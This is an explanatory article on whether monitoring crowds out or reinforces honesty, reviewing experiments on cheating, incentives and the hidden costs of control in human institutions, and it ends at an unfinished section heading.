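# Does monitoring crowd out honesty or reinforce it? Evidence from human institutions and its lessons for AI usage policies

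## What does it mean for monitoring to crowd out honesty?

Monitoring means observing or recording what people do so that someone can notice rule-breaking, whether or not there is a penalty. Schools, employers, tax offices and websites monitor people, as do companies that run AI systems, which publish usage rules and look for breaches. The usual argument for monitoring is that people break fewer rules when they expect to be caught. But a common worry is that people take monitoring as a sign of distrust, and that some then behave worse wherever they can get away with it.

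There is field evidence that monitoring can reduce cheating, and also that it can worsen behaviour it doesn't check. Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, put extra supervisors into some exam halls at a German university, and copying between neighbours disappeared. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to identify euro coins at home and told some of them that one box in four would be checked for mistakes. Those students were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the work late, although the checks did not cover punctuality.

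The end of the copying looks like deterrence, which is a reduction in rule-breaking caused by fear of detection and punishment. The same students might still copy in an empty room. Intrinsic honesty is how honest a person is when they expect no detection, reward or penalty. Monitoring crowds out honesty when it lowers intrinsic honesty, and crowds in honesty when it raises intrinsic honesty. For example, a student who thought copying was harmless might see the extra supervisors, conclude that the university cared, and stop copying her coursework as well. Economists also use "crowding out" and "crowding in" for effects on effort, and for the effects of payment and penalties. The late coins are an example of spillover, which is an effect of monitoring on unmonitored behaviour in another task, place or time. Spillover alone does not prove crowding out, since a worker who takes more care over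 the coins may need longer.

### What monitoring can change

People arguing about monitoring often conflate three quantities: how much rule-breaking happens under monitoring, how much happens outside it, and what honest people lose by being monitored.

Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 employees pad their expense claims and 20 pad their timesheets. The company starts to audit expenses. Fear of being caught stops 18 of the 20 expense padders, but the audit annoys three employees who had never padded a claim, and they start. The company now has five expense padders instead of 20, so by that measure the audit is a success. But if the company ends the audit a year later, the number may rise to 23. And if the annoyance has also raised the number of employees who pad timesheets from 20 to 40, the company has more cheating in total than before, and the increase is in timesheets, which it doesn't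 audit.

Belot and Schröder point out that an experimenter who measures only the monitored behaviour sees deterrence minus crowding out, and so cannot tell a strong deterrent with a large crowding-out effect from a weaker one with none. To separate the two effects, the experimenter has to measure behaviour that the monitoring does not cover, or the same behaviour after the monitoring stops.

Monitoring can harm honest people even when it doesn't crowd out honesty, and counts of rule-breaking don't measure that harm. In *Trust in workers key to corporate success*, the economist Chaudhuri (2022) calls productivity tracking demoralising and humiliating, and cites a *New York Times* finding that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States track individual workers' productivity. His article is an opinion piece, but the harm he describes is real and falls on people who were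 never going to cheat. They may also avoid things the rules allow because they fear being misjudged, which is known as a chilling effect.

### From blood donation to distrust

The idea that outside incentives can damage inner motives goes back to *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British sociologist Richard Titmuss compared blood donation in the United States, which relied mostly on paid donors, with the United Kingdom, which relied on volunteers. He argued that paid blood would be lower in quality, more wasteful to collect and morally inferior. Later writers often say he also predicted that payment would reduce the supply of blood, but Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that he did not. His argument about quality was about honesty, because a donor who needs the money has a reason to hide an illness. He had less evidence about motives, chiefly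 a Soviet survey in which only 72% of paid donors expected to keep giving if the payments stopped.

Economists were unimpressed. Kenneth Arrow, the most prominent of them to reply, objected that Titmuss had neither evidence that payment reduces giving nor a theory of why it would (van der Horst 2020, *Historical and pluralist perspectives on motivation crowding theory*).

In 1971 Edward Deci published three small experiments on what happens to people's interest in a task after someone pays them for it. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the first, in which 24 people assembled three-dimensional puzzles over three sessions. Partway through the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room on a pretext, and an observer secretly timed how long each person kept working on the puzzles instead of, say, reading a magazine. In the second session Deci offered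 one group a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third he told them the money had run out, and they spent much less time on the puzzles during the break than they had in the first session. The unpaid group's time fell by less.

Deci argued that payment changes a person's view of why they are doing something, so that a puzzle they had chosen for fun becomes a job they do for the dollar. Praise should not have this effect, because people hear it as encouragement, and in the third experiment it did not. The evidence was thin, and Ryan and colleagues, who work in the tradition Deci founded, call the first experiment underpowered and its result only marginally significant. Deci's method has lasted, though. He measured motivation by what people did when they thought nobody was observing them, and researchers on honesty also have to find out how people behave when they think they are unobserved.

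The Swiss economist Bruno Frey applied the idea to supervision. In *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (1993), he argued that closer monitoring can make employees work less, contrary to standard economic theory. Many employers and employees have an unwritten understanding, or "psychological contract", and he argued that employees who have one take closer monitoring as a sign of distrust. He expected this effect to outweigh the disciplining effect of monitoring in personal relationships, but not in abstract ones such as a competitive market. By this reasoning, a family firm risks more by watching its staff than a large company does by checking its suppliers. Van der Horst also credits Frey with the idea of spillover, the spread of lost motivation from one task to another. Frey and Reto Jegen later hypothesized that it spreads most easily between similar tasks and over short periods.

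Nearly all of this evidence concerns payment and effort. Deci's participants had no rule to break, and Frey's employees were slacking rather than stealing. Even the early tests of monitoring itself measured work. *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) found in the laboratory that most people worked harder under monitoring, with some crowding out once it passed a certain level. Workers can withdraw effort above the minimum without doing anything wrong, and those who do will not necessarily start to cheat. In the coin experiment, three students stole coins in each of the three groups, monitored or not, while punctuality got much worse. Groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a modest effect on theft, but the difference is a reason not to treat withdrawn goodwill and dishonesty as the same thing.

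### The dispute over payment

The evidence on payment is disputed. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the existing experiments and concluded that rewards did little harm to motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* and found the opposite. Rewards for taking part, for finishing and for doing well all reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Two years later, in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed.

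A more basic objection is that the typical experiment omits measures of performance that might contradict crowding out. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce raise it in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, which reviews more than 100 tests. In their own field experiment, they paid people for an enjoyable task and then unexpectedly stopped. Output, productivity and the number of people who quit fitted ordinary economics better than crowding out. They also found some evidence, which they treat as speculative, that unmet expectations of pay lower the quality of the work. Participants in Deci's first experiment had also just learned that the money was gone, so they may have been disappointed rather than less interested.

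The evidence on paying for blood is similarly disputed. Niza and colleagues found seven randomised studies with 93,328 participants, and could pool five of them. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with an incentive as without, but the margin of error ran from 0.91 to 1.63, so they concluded that incentives had no effect. The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim drew on a wider set of field studies, in which 18 of 19 incentives raised donations, according to *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences*, a summary from the labour-economics institute IZA. *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S* reports a small increase in unpaid blood donation after paid plasma centres opened in Canada. The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from Mellström and Johannesson, who in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* offered Swedes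 about $7 to become donors. The offer put women off but made no significant difference to men, and Niza and colleagues note that larger studies did not reproduce this difference.

The two camps disagree about whether paying donors helps, but neither finds that it generally drives them away. CEPR, a network of economists, complains that guidelines worldwide still reflect Titmuss's conjecture.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Niza and colleagues observe that economists look for crowding out while the incentive is in force, and psychologists look for it after the incentive ends. They knew of no study that followed blood donors after the payments stopped, so payment could raise donations while it lasts and still weaken the habit of giving without the studies detecting it. Similarly, a study that counts cheating only while supervisors are in the room would miss any dishonesty that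 monitoring causes after they leave.

### How researchers measure hidden dishonesty

People who cheat do not usually admit it, so researchers measure dishonesty indirectly, most often by having people roll a die in private and report the result. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) had students in Zurich do this and paid them the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a six earned nothing. The experimenters could not tell whether any one student had lied, but they knew that a group of honest students would report each number about one time in six.

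Suppose 600 people each roll a die. If all are honest, about 100 will report each number. Instead, 40 report a six, which pays nothing, and 210 report a five, which pays the most. Nobody gains by inventing a six, so those 40 are presumably telling the truth. Honest people roll a six only one time in six, so there are about 240 honest people, or 40% of the group. There are also 110 more fives than there should be. These come from people who would claim a five whatever they rolled, but one in six of them really did roll a five and is not counted in the excess. Multiplying 110 by 6/5 therefore gives 132 outright liars, or 22%. The remaining 38% lied only on some rolls, or lied by less than they could have.

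The real figures were close to these. Of 389 first-time participants, 6.4% reported a six, which paid nothing, and 35% reported a five, which paid the most. This implies that about 39% were honest and at most 22% lied to get the maximum payment. Another 27% reported a four, far more than expected by chance, apparently because a four looks less suspicious. When the experimenters dropped the die and let people choose a payment, 85% took the full five francs, so a little of the restraint in the main experiment may be reluctance to look greedy rather than honesty.

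Other researchers have since repeated the task in dozens of countries. *Preferences for Truth-telling* combines their results on a scale where 0 means full honesty and 1 means that everyone claims the top payment. The average is 0.234, so people pass up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. Private reports come as close as any method to measuring intrinsic honesty, because people have almost no reason to fear detection.

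The estimate of the share of honest people is noisy because it rests on the few who report the worst roll, and that number varies a lot in small groups. In one set of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's sessions, two of 79 people in the ordinary condition reported a six, which paid nothing, and nine of 80 did so when the experimenters tripled the stakes. Taken at face value, the share of honest people was 15% in the first group and 68% in the second, but the overall patterns of reports did not differ significantly at the 5% level. A small experiment on whether monitoring lowers honesty could easily produce a gap like that by chance.

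In an exam, an examiner can include a question that nobody can solve from the course or the information on the page, and leave the answer somewhere off limits, such as a website. A correct answer then suggests that a particular student cheated, which a die report never does. The method is unreliable if the question has only a few options, because students may guess correctly, and it catches only those who look where the examiner put the answer.

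Researchers can detect copying without setting a trap by comparing the answers of students who sat next to each other. In the German exams studied in *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019), every student answered the same 30 multiple-choice questions in the same order, in a randomly assigned seat. Two students who know the material will agree on many answers wherever they sit, so the researchers compared real neighbours with pairs of students who sat apart, and treated the extra agreement between neighbours as copying. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers, because two students seldom pick the same wrong option by chance. Levitt and Lin, in *Catching Cheating Students*, found this pattern in a science course at a top American university, and estimated that at least 10% of the students had copied.

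When the instructors of that course assigned seats at random and added supervision, copying almost vanished, but because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much the supervision contributed. Matching also misses cheating with crib notes and phones. Because it is used on supervised exams, it measures only how much students cheat while being watched. A university that wanted to know whether strict supervision had made its students less honest would have to test them outside those exams.

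Surveys can measure behaviour that leaves no trace of this kind. In a list experiment, the researcher gives one group four harmless statements and asks each person only how many are true of them. A second group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used a banned source in an exam". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of the second group have done it, and no single answer gives anyone away. In randomised response, an older technique, each person flips a coin in private, says yes on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. If 60% say yes, 50 of those points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% are admitting to the act. Both techniques need large samples and depend on people believing that the researcher cannot work out what they did.

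## Why might being watched weaken or strengthen honesty?

Economists often treat cheating as a bet. A person who cheats gains g, and with probability p someone catches them and they pay a penalty s, so the expected penalty is p times s. A person who cared about nothing else would cheat whenever g was the larger of the two. But people who roll a die in private pass up most of what they could gain by lying about it, so the model needs a moral cost, m, which is how much it bothers someone to cheat. The person cheats when

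g − ps > m.

Monitoring raises p. It may also lower m by some amount c, which is crowding out, or raise it, which is crowding in.

Suppose that the gain from cheating, g, is 10, the penalty, s, is 20, and moral costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20 across a large group. At first the chance of detection is 5%, so the expected penalty is 1 and cheating is worth 9. The 45% of people with a moral cost below 9 cheat. Monitoring then raises the chance of detection to 25%, so the expected penalty is 5 and cheating is worth 5. If nothing else changed, 25% would cheat. But monitoring also lowers everyone's moral cost by 2, so anyone who started below 7 cheats, which is 35%. Where the monitoring does not reach, cheating is still worth 9, so anyone who started below 11 cheats, which is 55%.

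Some crowding out occurs even where people are watched. Cheating fell from 45% to 35%, but it would have fallen to 25% if moral costs had stayed the same. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a survey of 50 experiments, makes this kind of comparison for an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala. People contributed 37 units on average to a team project without a bonus and 53 with a large one. Without crowding out, the bonus would have added 25 units, about nine more than it did.

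Monitoring's overall effect on cheating depends on how much the institution can watch. In the example, monitoring raises the expected penalty by 4 where it applies and lowers the moral cost by 2 everywhere, so total cheating falls only if monitoring covers more than half of the opportunities to cheat.

The effect of monitoring also depends on whether moral costs fall gradually as monitoring increases or all at once when it begins. Suppose any monitoring at all causes the full loss of 2. A light regime that raises the chance of detection from 5% to 10% then adds only 1 to the expected penalty, so cheating rises from 45% to 50% even where the monitoring applies. Monitoring would reduce cheating only if it raised the chance of detection above 15%.

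### What a choice to monitor reveals

Frey argued that monitoring changes how much cheating bothers people because they take it as a sign of distrust. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2003) worked out how such a signal could affect entirely rational people, though their main case is a reward.

An employer wants a worker to do a task that would be worth 11 to him, before counting his effort. The effort is a burden of 6 if the task is easy and 14 if it is unpleasant. She knows which it is. He doesn't, though he has picked up hints from other people. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he expects a burden of 10 and is willing to try. If the task is easy, she knows that he has probably heard good things about it, and she offers no bonus. If it is unpleasant, she worries that he has heard bad things, and she may offer a bonus of 5 to be safe. The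 worker can follow this reasoning, so when she offers the bonus he concludes that the burden will be 14. He still does the task, because 11 plus 5 is more than 14. But if she drops the bonus next week he will refuse, although he would have tried the task without a bonus before she offered one.

Bénabou and Tirole show that, in general, a larger bonus gets more work out of people while it lasts, since otherwise no employer would pay it, but also lowers their opinion of the task.

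The same logic covers punishment. A parent who threatens a child with a severe penalty for smoking reveals a worry that the child will enjoy it. Bénabou and Tirole suppose that the parent can catch the child only some of the time, and that the child knows when. The threat deters him when she can catch him. When she can't, it only hints that smoking is fun, so he is more likely to smoke than if she had never made it. In the worked example, monitoring likewise reduces cheating where people are watched and increases it where they are not.

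The argument holds only if the person who sets the incentive knows something the other person does not, and is more inclined to use the incentive when the news is bad. Bénabou and Tirole expect this more often with children, who are still learning what they are good at, than in standard jobs, where everyone with the same job description gets the same contract. This seriously limits how well the argument applies to honesty, because an adult already knows how he feels about stealing and will not learn much about it from his employer's cameras. He may infer from them that stealing is easy, or that his employer thinks he might do it.

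The idea that he would resent this and behave worse as a result depends on a further assumption about feelings. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, assume that people feel guilty when they do less than they think someone expects of them. A controller seems to expect little, so people can give her little without guilt.

If distrust is what lowers moral costs, it should matter who chose the monitoring. The harm should be greatest when the person who chose it knows the people being watched, and should disappear when a law or a lottery imposed the monitoring. An experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, fits this prediction. German students sent money to a partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to return. Some senders could threaten a fine if they got back less than they asked for. For a given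 amount sent, partners returned less when the sender threatened the fine, and more when the sender could have threatened it but didn't. Only a third of the senders who could threaten a fine chose not to, and they earned 50% more than those who made the threat.

It is hard to test outside the laboratory how people respond when monitoring signals distrust. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people use the strongest incentives on those least likely to comply, so a researcher who compares monitored and unmonitored groups may find more cheating under monitoring even where monitoring reduces it. Assigning the monitoring at random removes this bias, but people who know it was random learn nothing from it about what their manager thinks of them. The researcher therefore has to assign monitoring at random while participants believe that the manager decided.

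### Learning that other people cheat

Monitoring may also change what people believe about one another. Bénabou and Tirole's later paper, *Laws and Norms* (2025), starts from the idea that people care what others infer about them from their behaviour. Other people will think badly of a passenger without a ticket if 95 in 100 buy one, but he is ordinary if only 50 do. Governments usually know more than the public about how many people break a rule, so people may take sudden tough enforcement as a sign that rule-breaking is common, which makes it less shameful. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a government worried about this should set milder penalties than it otherwise would. They add that strict policing of taxes, which the state can observe, may persuade people that their neighbours are selfish, and so weaken cooperation that only neighbours can see.

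This applies where most people are honest. Where few people are, honesty earns more admiration the rarer it is, so news of widespread cheating could make honesty more attractive. Bénabou and Tirole find that social pressure is usually weakest when about half of people comply.

An experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele comes close to isolating the effect of what a sanction signals about other people. Pairs of players each chose how hard to work in a game where the result depended on the lower of their two efforts. When the experimenters imposed sanctions for slacking, people worked harder and expected their partners to do the same. When the sanctions came from a third party who had seen the previous round, players who had worked hard became pessimistic about their partners and cut back. These players had done nothing wrong, so they had no reason to feel accused. They seem to have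 concluded that the third party had seen their partner slacking.

That suggests how to tell this mechanism from distrust. It should change people's answers when researchers ask how many others cheat, and it should affect people who hear about the monitoring but aren't watched themselves. It should also disappear if everyone already knows the true rate of cheating, whereas knowing the rate won't make someone feel less insulted by an employer's distrust.

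### Turning a fine into a price

In 1998 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that these centres averaged eight late pickups a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after they dropped it. The four centres without a fine stayed at eight to ten throughout.

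The popular explanation, as the paper's title suggests, is that the fine became a price. Parents had thought of the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, which they shouldn't abuse. Once they could pay for lateness, they could be late as often as they liked without guilt. In the model, the fine raised s slightly and removed much of m.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve any change in parents' consciences. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, the centre might expel their child. The fine led them to believe that the manager was mild and that 10 shekels was probably the worst they faced. If this explanation is right, the expected penalty fell while m stayed the same, and the best-known example of crowding out did not involve crowding out. It also explains more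 easily why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents still remembered what they had learned about the manager. The norms account needs an extra assumption to explain this, which Gneezy and Rustichini phrase as "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling parents from the start that the centre would never expel anyone. If lateness still doubled after the centre introduced the fine, parents would not be reacting to what the fine revealed about the manager.

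Pricing probably matters less for monitoring than for fines. The centres already noted the names of late parents, so the study changed the penalty but not the monitoring. The pricing effect needs a stated price, so a warning with no amount attached should not trigger it. People who treat a fine as a price should also break the rule openly and pay, as the parents did. Someone who pads an expense claim has to hide it, so he seems unlikely to think of himself as a paying customer.

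### Whether people accept the monitoring

In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year, after which it would dock pay. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, ten times as many firefighters as the year before called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. The timing suggests retaliation against a rule they thought the department had no right to impose. Pricing could also explain the increase, if firefighters came to see 15 days as an allowance to use up, and so could distrust.

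Employers try to prevent this reaction by justifying their controls. Schnedler and Vadovic quote a code of conduct from the telecoms company Verizon, which presents searches and monitoring as a general policy that protects employees and company assets. They tested both parts of that justification with a game devised by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, in which one player decides how many of 120 points to give up for another, who can first insist on a minimum of 10. In the ordinary version, receivers who insisted on the minimum lost about seven points that the giver would otherwise have volunteered. The loss was significantly smaller when there was an even chance that the receiver faced a computer programmed to give as little as possible, so that the minimum was not aimed at the human giver. It was also smaller when the minimum stopped the giver from taking points that already belonged to the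 receiver.

Schnedler and Vadovic define legitimate control as control that does not make people think less is expected of them, and they use legitimacy to explain when control comes across as distrust. Other evidence suggests that people also care about motives. In Dickinson and Villeval's experiment, heavy monitoring led to crowding out only when the worker and the boss had met and the boss's earnings rose with the worker's output. Workers seem to have minded heavy monitoring mainly when someone they knew was profiting from it.

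The difference from distrust is clearest when the authority is remote and has no opinion of people as individuals. A national tax rule need not make anyone feel distrusted, but people may still think it unfair and cheat on it. Between 1990 and 1993 British councils replaced a property tax with an unpopular poll tax, a flat charge on each adult. Besley, Jensen and Persson, whose study Bénabou and Tirole summarise in *Laws and Norms*, found that evasion rose from about 3% to about 15% and was still above its old level in 2009, long after the property-based tax had returned. The poll tax was not a form of monitoring, but its history suggests that a rule people reject can damage compliance long after the rule is gone.

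### How monitoring might make people more honest

People may take enforcement as a sign that a rule matters. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole argue that what people infer depends on what they think the authority knows. If they think it knows how many people cheat, tough enforcement suggests that many do. If they think it knows how much harm cheating causes, tough enforcement suggests that the harm is large, which makes people who care about others less likely to cheat. Bénabou and Tirole therefore recommend harsher penalties than usual in the second case, and they expect people to draw the same conclusion about other offences that seem to cause the same kind of harm. For example, if a hospital starts auditing hand-washing, its staff might conclude that infections are a bigger problem than they had realised and take more care with equipment too.

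If people respond to the message a penalty sends, its size shouldn't matter much. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment by Juan Camilo Cárdenas in which villagers played a game that set private gain against the good of the group. A fine made them behave less selfishly than the money at stake could explain, and raising it from low to high made almost no further difference. Cárdenas thought the fine had made them aware that their choices affected everyone.

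Monitoring can also reassure honest people that others are not getting away with cheating. Many people are willing to pay their taxes or do their share of the work as long as they think others are doing the same. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, a penalty too small to deter anyone had no effect on contributions to a common fund when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the participants voted for it. People may respect rules they have chosen, but the votes also led them to expect larger contributions from one another, and those expectations largely explained how much they gave.

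A researcher could test for reassurance by monitoring everyone except one person and telling her so. Her risk of being caught hasn't changed, so deterrence should not change her behaviour. If she becomes more honest, she probably now trusts the others to be honest, and her honesty should fall again when the monitoring ends. If she becomes less honest, she has probably taken the monitoring as evidence that the others were cheating.

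Finally, monitoring could build habits. A commuter who buys a ticket every morning because inspectors are common may keep buying one without thinking after they have gone. Monitoring could also gradually weaken honesty. Hwang and Bowles, in a model that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes set out, assume that people tend to adopt whichever values seem most common around them, and that incentives make it harder to tell why someone behaves well. If inspectors are everywhere, nobody can tell who would have bought a ticket anyway. Suppose 60 commuters in 100 are honest by conviction, but a quarter of them now seem merely afraid of a fine. Observers then count only 45, so honesty no longer looks like the majority value and people become less likely to adopt it. Either way, the effect should grow with exposure, so a year of inspections should have a more lasting effect than a week, whereas distrust and reassurance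 should begin as soon as people learn of the monitoring.

Behaviour can also stay different after monitoring ends for reasons other than habit. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2024) reports eight experiments in which players acting as employers offered wages to players acting as workers and asked for a level of effort. In some rounds the contract included a fine or a bonus, which could secure at most 12 units of effort out of a possible 20. After the fines and bonuses ended, workers volunteered less effort than they would have if they had never experienced them. Most of the fall happened because employers offered lower wages than before, while workers responded to any given wage much as they always had. If staff still do less after a workplace stops monitoring them, the reason may be that their managers now treat them differently.

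## Do people in laboratory experiments respond badly to being controlled?

Some people respond badly to being controlled, although later experiments found fewer of them than the best-known one did. The best-known experiment is Falk and Kosfeld's minimum-gift game, which Schnedler and Vadovic adapted to study legitimacy. One player, the giver, starts with 120 points, and the other, the receiver, starts with none. Each point the giver hands over becomes two points for the receiver, so a gift of 40 leaves them with 80 each. The receiver can either leave the giver's choice open or set a minimum gift. The giver names a gift for each case before learning which one the receiver chose. The players are anonymous to each other and play only once.

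In *Distrust*, Falk and Kosfeld (2004) found that students in Zurich gave less on average when the receiver imposed a minimum of 10 points. The average gift was 17.5 points with the minimum and 23 without it. Of the 72 givers, 57% gave less under the minimum, and their average gift fell from 32 points to 19. If people cared only about money and fair shares, the minimum could never hurt the receiver, because a selfish giver would hand over 10 points instead of none and a fair-minded one who meant to give 40 would still give 40.

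The drop from 23 to 17.5 combines a gain and a larger loss. If the minimum had only raised every gift below 10 to exactly 10, the average would have risen to 25, so the receiver gains 2 points by forcing stingy people to give more. The actual average was 7.5 points below 25. That difference is the hidden cost of control, the loss a controller suffers because the controlled person volunteers less.

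*The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the published version of the study, also covers minimums of 5 and 20. A minimum of 5 cut the average gift from 25 points to 12, so receivers who imposed it earned about half as much as those who didn't. A minimum of 10 reduced their earnings by about a quarter, and a minimum of 20 made no significant difference. The smallest minimum offended givers at least as much as the larger ones and guaranteed less from selfish ones. Most receivers seem to have expected this, since about three-quarters chose not to impose a minimum of 5, but only about half chose not to impose one of 20.

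Falk and Kosfeld thought givers were reacting to distrust, and tested this by imposing the minimum of 10 themselves, so that the receiver had no say. The average gift was then 28.7 points, compared with 17.5 when the receiver had chosen the same minimum. Givers evidently objected to another player's decision to impose the minimum, not to the minimum itself. Asked afterwards, 86% of givers agreed that imposing it signalled distrust, though Falk and Kosfeld admit that they may have prompted this answer by using the word.

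The game measures goodwill rather than honesty, because a giver who hands over 10 points has broken no rule. Falk and Kosfeld connect the two with a story from the memoirs of David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard. In the late 1930s he worked at General Electric, which guarded its tool bins closely against theft, and he recalled that many employees responded by stealing tools whenever they could. The story illustrates crowding out well, but Packard told it to explain why his own company left its storerooms open, and nobody measured how much was stolen.

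### Repeating the game in Jena and Trento

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with 476 students, using minimums of 5 and 10. They found hidden costs again, but these were usually too small to outweigh what the receiver gained from the minimum. An earlier version, *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010), gives detailed results for three of the repetitions and for a further experiment in which students received a flat fee whatever they did. The table shows the average gift in points.

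| Students | Minimum of 5: choice left open | Minimum of 5: imposed | Minimum of 10: choice left open | Minimum of 10: imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich (original study) | 25.1 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 16.7 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Trento, mostly business and economics | 11.2 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Jena, mostly business and economics | 20.5 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| Jena, flat fee | 21.4 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 20.6 |

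The paid students in Jena and Trento differed from those in Zurich mainly in how much they gave when the receiver left the choice open. In the first Jena experiment, they gave significantly less than the Zurich students when the choice was open and about the same when the receiver imposed a minimum. Because they volunteered less, they had less to withdraw in response to control. In Trento, where students were the least generous, gifts were slightly higher with the minimum than without it. Receivers in Jena seem to have understood how their partners would behave, since 83% of them imposed the minimum of 10 in the first experiment, compared with 29% in Zurich.

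It isn't clear why Zurich was different. Referees suggested that students in Jena, in the former East Germany, might mind control less because they had grown up with a more favourable attitude to authority. They cited an international survey in which East Germany scored far below Switzerland on valuing self-expression. The Trento experiment tested this explanation, because Italy scores more than twice as high as East Germany on the same measure. But only 29% of givers in Trento cut their gift in response to the minimum of 5, compared with 40% in the first Jena experiment and 64% in Zurich. The Zurich students also received the equivalent of about €6.50 for turning up, compared with €2.50 in Jena, so the points mattered more to the Jena students. Ploner and colleagues concluded that the original result came from the particular students who took part.

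They also gave their students a questionnaire that Falk and Kosfeld had used, which describes workplace situations and asks how motivated the reader would feel. Like the students in Zurich, those in Jena and Trento said they would be clearly less motivated under a boss who controlled them. They ran the flat-fee experiment to find out why the students were so much more hostile to control in their answers than in their behaviour. When no money depended on the game, the minimum significantly reduced what receivers got.

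The most likely reason is that generosity cost the students on the flat fee nothing. In the groups facing a minimum of 10, they gave twice as much as paid students when the receiver left the choice open, so they could cut their giving by more when the receiver imposed the minimum. A survey that asks employees how they would react to monitoring probably has the same weakness, because people who overstate the goodwill they would show will also overstate how much of it they would withdraw.

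Some givers in the original experiment may have used the receiver's minimum as an excuse to be selfish, since they kept any points they didn't give. The flat fee also removed that motive, and about 45% still cut their gifts. Some people do seem to dislike being controlled, even if they show it most readily when they lose no points by it.

### Audits and effort

The receiver's minimum rules out the worst behaviour, whereas monitoring only makes it risky. Dickinson and Villeval studied monitoring with 182 students in Lyon. Half played workers, who had one minute to uncover a hidden curve on a screen by clicking along it and were supposed to climb to a height of 75 out of 100. Ordinary clicks were too slow to get there, and workers lost points for faster ones, about 20 on average for the whole climb. A worker earned 100 points unless an audit showed that he had fallen short, in which case he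 earned 60, or 20 if he had not reached 40. The boss chose the chance of an audit, and the worker knew it before he started.

For a worker who cared only about money, the climb would be worth it only if the chance of an audit was at least one half, because it cost 20 points and he risked losing 40. If the chance was lower, he would stop at 40, which he could reach for free, and if there were no audits he wouldn't start.

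Workers did better than this. About a quarter of them reached 75 when they knew there would be no audit, and nearly a third did when the chance of one was between 10% and 30%. Monitoring still made a difference, since 18% of workers stopped below 40 without audits and 4% did with them. Once audits were possible, making them more likely did not reduce that share further, but it led more workers to reach 75.

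Dickinson and Villeval also varied how well workers knew their boss. In half of the rounds, workers and bosses stayed anonymous and changed partners each time. In the other half, each pair spent five minutes interviewing each other about personal topics, such as siblings and holidays, and then played ten rounds side by side. Among these pairs, output fell once the chance of an audit passed about one half, and rose again only when an audit was almost certain. At these high audit rates, the difference in output between the pairs and the strangers was not statistically significant. The result is clearer in a regression that adjusts for the difficulty of the curve, for the sessions in which the boss earned more when the worker climbed higher. Each extra ten percentage points in the chance of an audit raised output by 1.1 points among strangers, but by almost exactly zero among pairs who had met.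 Among those pairs, crowding out therefore seems to have cancelled the deterrent effect of audits without exceeding it.

When the boss received a fixed fee that did not depend on output, workers performed better as audits became more likely, whether or not they had met the boss. Dickinson and Villeval think workers saw no selfish motive in a boss who did not profit from their work. They also suggest that workers may slack to punish a boss who audits too much, which would not work on a boss with a fixed fee because he loses no money. The two explanations have different implications for larger institutions. Workers who care about the boss's motives may resent any authority that profits from watching them, whereas workers who want to retaliate may have less reason to slack in a large organisation, where slacking may do little harm.

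Bosses who had met their workers and chose not to audit them earned 93 points a round on average, against 68 for those who set the chance of an audit above one half. This gap does not show that distrust lowered earnings, because bosses audited more after a worker had done badly, so the heavily audited workers were partly those who were already slacking. Bosses also chose no audit in only 53 of 1,820 rounds.

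People tolerated control better when it didn't look like a personal judgement or a grab for money, both in Lyon and in Schnedler and Vadovic's variations on the minimum-gift game.

### Bribes for choosing a plumber

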